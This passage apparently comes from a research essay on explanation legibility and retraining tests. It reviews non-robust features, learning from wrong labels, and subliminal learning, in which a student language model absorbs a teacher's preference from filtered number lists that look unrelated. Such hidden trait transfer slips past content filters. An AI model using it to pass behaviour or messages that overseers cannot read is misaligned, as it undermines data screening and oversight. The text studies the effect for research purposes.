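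Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in a random-class experiment to faint traces of robust features. The fixed-rule results are harder to explain this way, because the visible object in them points to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that their fixed-rule networks followed the non-robust features more than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary adversarial examples, the networks followed the non-robust features more under one way of limiting the change (33.2% against 27.3%) but followed the visible ones more under the other (40.4% against 23.7%).

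*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images themselves are unaltered. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

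In another of Wallace's experiments, a digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy labelled photographs of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled photographs reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits. Together, the two accuracies imply that its fidelity to the first network is between 90.1% and 91.9%. The retraining test therefore succeeded without any images of digits in the training set, although that set was far larger than a class-level summary.

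Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but say that features pass between the networks, since their own experiments work even when the networks have different architectures. The disagreement matters little here, because a person cannot read the information on either account.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise a more serious objection to the claim that these features are generally useful. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version using ordinary classification and three methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They scored each network by fitting a linear classifier to what it had learned and dividing the classifier's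 accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features therefore seem to suit one way of learning, and a retraining test that changes only the architecture won't detect this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which don't.

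Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is convincing for explanations made of pictures, but less so for rules. In the pixel example, "add up all the values and check the sign" is a complete explanation that anyone can understand, even though nobody could apply it by eye.

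### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Many networks can use non-robust features, but in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data work mainly for a student that starts from the same model as its teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The teacher, a language model, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the lists without seeing the instruction, and it then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

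Li and colleagues ran this test with a 7-billion-parameter model and a teacher that preferred cats. The student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the base model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference.

Cloud and colleagues also designed the digit experiment described earlier, in which a student learns to recognise digits by matching a teacher's unrelated extra outputs on random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times with three extra outputs, giving each student its teacher's starting weights. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy on real digits, with individual runs ranging from 26.31% to 76.04%.

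In the version by Li and colleagues, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.52%, which is no better than guessing.

### Why the starting weights matter

The mechanism appears in a small network with hidden value $h = ax$, class output $uh$ and extra output $vh$, where training changes only $a$. The teacher starts with $a = 0$ and $u = v = 1$, and learning the task raises $a$ to 2, so both outputs become $2x$. A student with the same $u$ and $v$ must raise $a$ to 2 to match the teacher's extra output, which also makes its class output correct. A student with $u = 1$ and $v = -1$ matches the extra output with $a = -2$, so its class output is $-2x$, the negative of the teacher's.

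Cloud and colleagues' theorem makes a similar argument for networks in general. A simplified version assumes that the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that training gave the teacher, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the outputs on some input with respect to the weights, at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

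$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, for any input. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step on some loss, $\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla L$, the student's step changes its value of $L$ by about $-(\eta/\epsilon)\|J\Delta\|^2$, which cannot be positive. Matching the teacher on noise then lowers the student's loss on digits or leaves it unchanged.

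The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights and take small steps. If their starting weights differ, their outputs differ partly for that reason, and the student's $J$ belongs to a different network from the teacher's, so the inequality no longer follows.

The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps, although the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, about what guessing would give, even though the student matched the extra outputs about as well as before.

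### Whether a shared start is necessary

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues, as Li and colleagues do, that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo found exceptions among small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained many students on number lists and counted those with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had. The table shows results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

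| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference sometimes transferred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, with a median gain of 2.5 points in the 14% of runs that beat every control. Transfer between language models therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without a shared model. Among the OLMo models, students that shared only the pretraining text gained slightly more than those that shared only the starting weights (3.4 against 2.1 points). Similar pretraining may give two networks enough in common for a preference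 to transfer.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A person with a frequency table could in principle detect such a signal, but not how it relates to elephants.

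The effect also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small correction to the weights instead of the weights themselves. With 25,800 number lists, Feng and colleagues found that a student named the cat 87% of the time when it trained with the smallest correction and 3% of the time when all its weights could change. But full training also produced the effect with far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed it in full training too, so LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't its only cause.

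Preferences are simple traits that a short instruction can also produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested something more like a classifier's learned function. They taught a language model, the teacher, to predict the four outputs of a random network with 420 parameters, then had it write word lists and answers to unrelated questions. They trained a student from the same base model on this text and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula fitted to real examples. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose explained none of the variance.

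### A shared start as a confound

A surrogate that begins with the target model's starting weights may thus recover behaviour that the explanation doesn't convey to other learners. Suppose such a surrogate reaches 90% fidelity, while surrogates trained on the same summary from fresh weights average 60%. The 30-point difference depends on starting weights that no reader of the summary has, so only the 60% can be credited to the explanation.

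Small graph and image networks are easy to train from new random weights, but language models almost always start from a published pretrained model. The BERT teacher and BERT students in the attention experiments presumably started from the same pretrained weights, so some of the students' gains may not carry over to learners that start from different ones. The BiLSTM student avoids this problem because it does not share BERT's weights.

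Retraining with fresh weights and a different architecture prevents most subliminal learning, but the new model can still learn from non-robust features. A summary can therefore pass a carefully controlled retraining test even if people cannot read it.

### Content and legibility

Retraining is meant to measure what a summary contains, and a separate experiment can measure whether people can read it, so the test is arguably not at fault when a model learns from a summary that people cannot read. A compressed photograph contains the picture although nobody can see it in the bytes, and it would be odd to reject a test of the compression for that reason. Some uses need only the content, such as when a developer publishes a summary so that others can train on it without the original data. An explanatory picture that everyone understands may also leave out most of what the model does, and a study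 with people could easily miss this if they fill the gaps from their own knowledge.

This defence is sound as long as nobody presents the retraining score as evidence of understanding. It is weaker when researchers use the score to choose or optimise explanations, because a search for the best training material will tend to find unreadable patterns if they train a surrogate well. For example, distilled images became noisier while their usefulness for training still grew. The extreme case is the single ridge-regression example that reproduces a whole weight vector. Researchers then have to include legibility in the search, because measuring it afterwards may only confirm that it has been lost.

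### When the person learns and the network does not

People can also understand explanations that a model cannot learn from. Suppose a target model takes inputs with 20 yes-or-no features and chooses the positive class whenever features 3 and 7 agree. A person who reads that rule knows how the model classifies every input, but a standard learner cannot train on the rule because it needs labelled inputs.

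Someone can generate training examples by filling in all 20 features at random and labelling each input by the rule. Whether a model can learn the rule from these examples depends on the learning algorithm. Naive Bayes does no better than chance, as in the earlier example where the class is the product of two features, and neither does logistic regression. A decision tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for starting with feature 3, because every possible first split leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5, apart from chance variation. An algorithm that checks every pair of features can find the rule.

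A low score would reflect the learner more than the rule. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because the rule can label any number of examples. It is better to apply the rule directly to test inputs and count how often its output matches the target model's, as with any transparent surrogate.

Explanations in words have the same problem when they rely on a reader's knowledge. A chemist can apply the rule "contains a nitro group" precisely, but a graph network would need molecules with the group marked or labelled.

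### A joint test

A joint test would give the same summary to several kinds of learner:

- surrogates with the target model's architecture and fresh starting weights, each trained several times
- surrogates with another architecture and, if possible, another way of learning
- people, who study the summary and then predict the target model's choices on new inputs

Training another surrogate from the target model's own starting weights would show how much a shared start contributes. Each group also needs a control that receives the same number of random real inputs, labelled by the target model. For people, the test inputs should include many of the target model's errors, since anyone who knows what a cat looks like can predict an accurate cat classifier's outputs without an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar design, with several kinds of student and a small human study, but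 they provided explanations alongside ordinary examples.

The part of the study that tests people has to be fairly large. Suppose people predict 70% of the choices correctly after seeing random examples and 80% after seeing the summary. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 290 independent predictions per group. One person's predictions aren't independent of each other, so the real number is higher. Each group in Pruthi and colleagues' study made 200 predictions.

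| Result compared with the controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the surrogate with the target model's starting weights does well | The summary works through the shared start |
| Fresh surrogates do well, but not those with another architecture | The summary suits one network design |
| All surrogates do well, but people don't | The information is there, but people cannot read it |
| People do well, but surrogates don't | People use background knowledge, or the conversion into training data lost something |

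A poor result from human participants would still need checking, because it depends on who takes part. A toxicologist, for example, might understand synthetic molecules much better than crowdworkers would.
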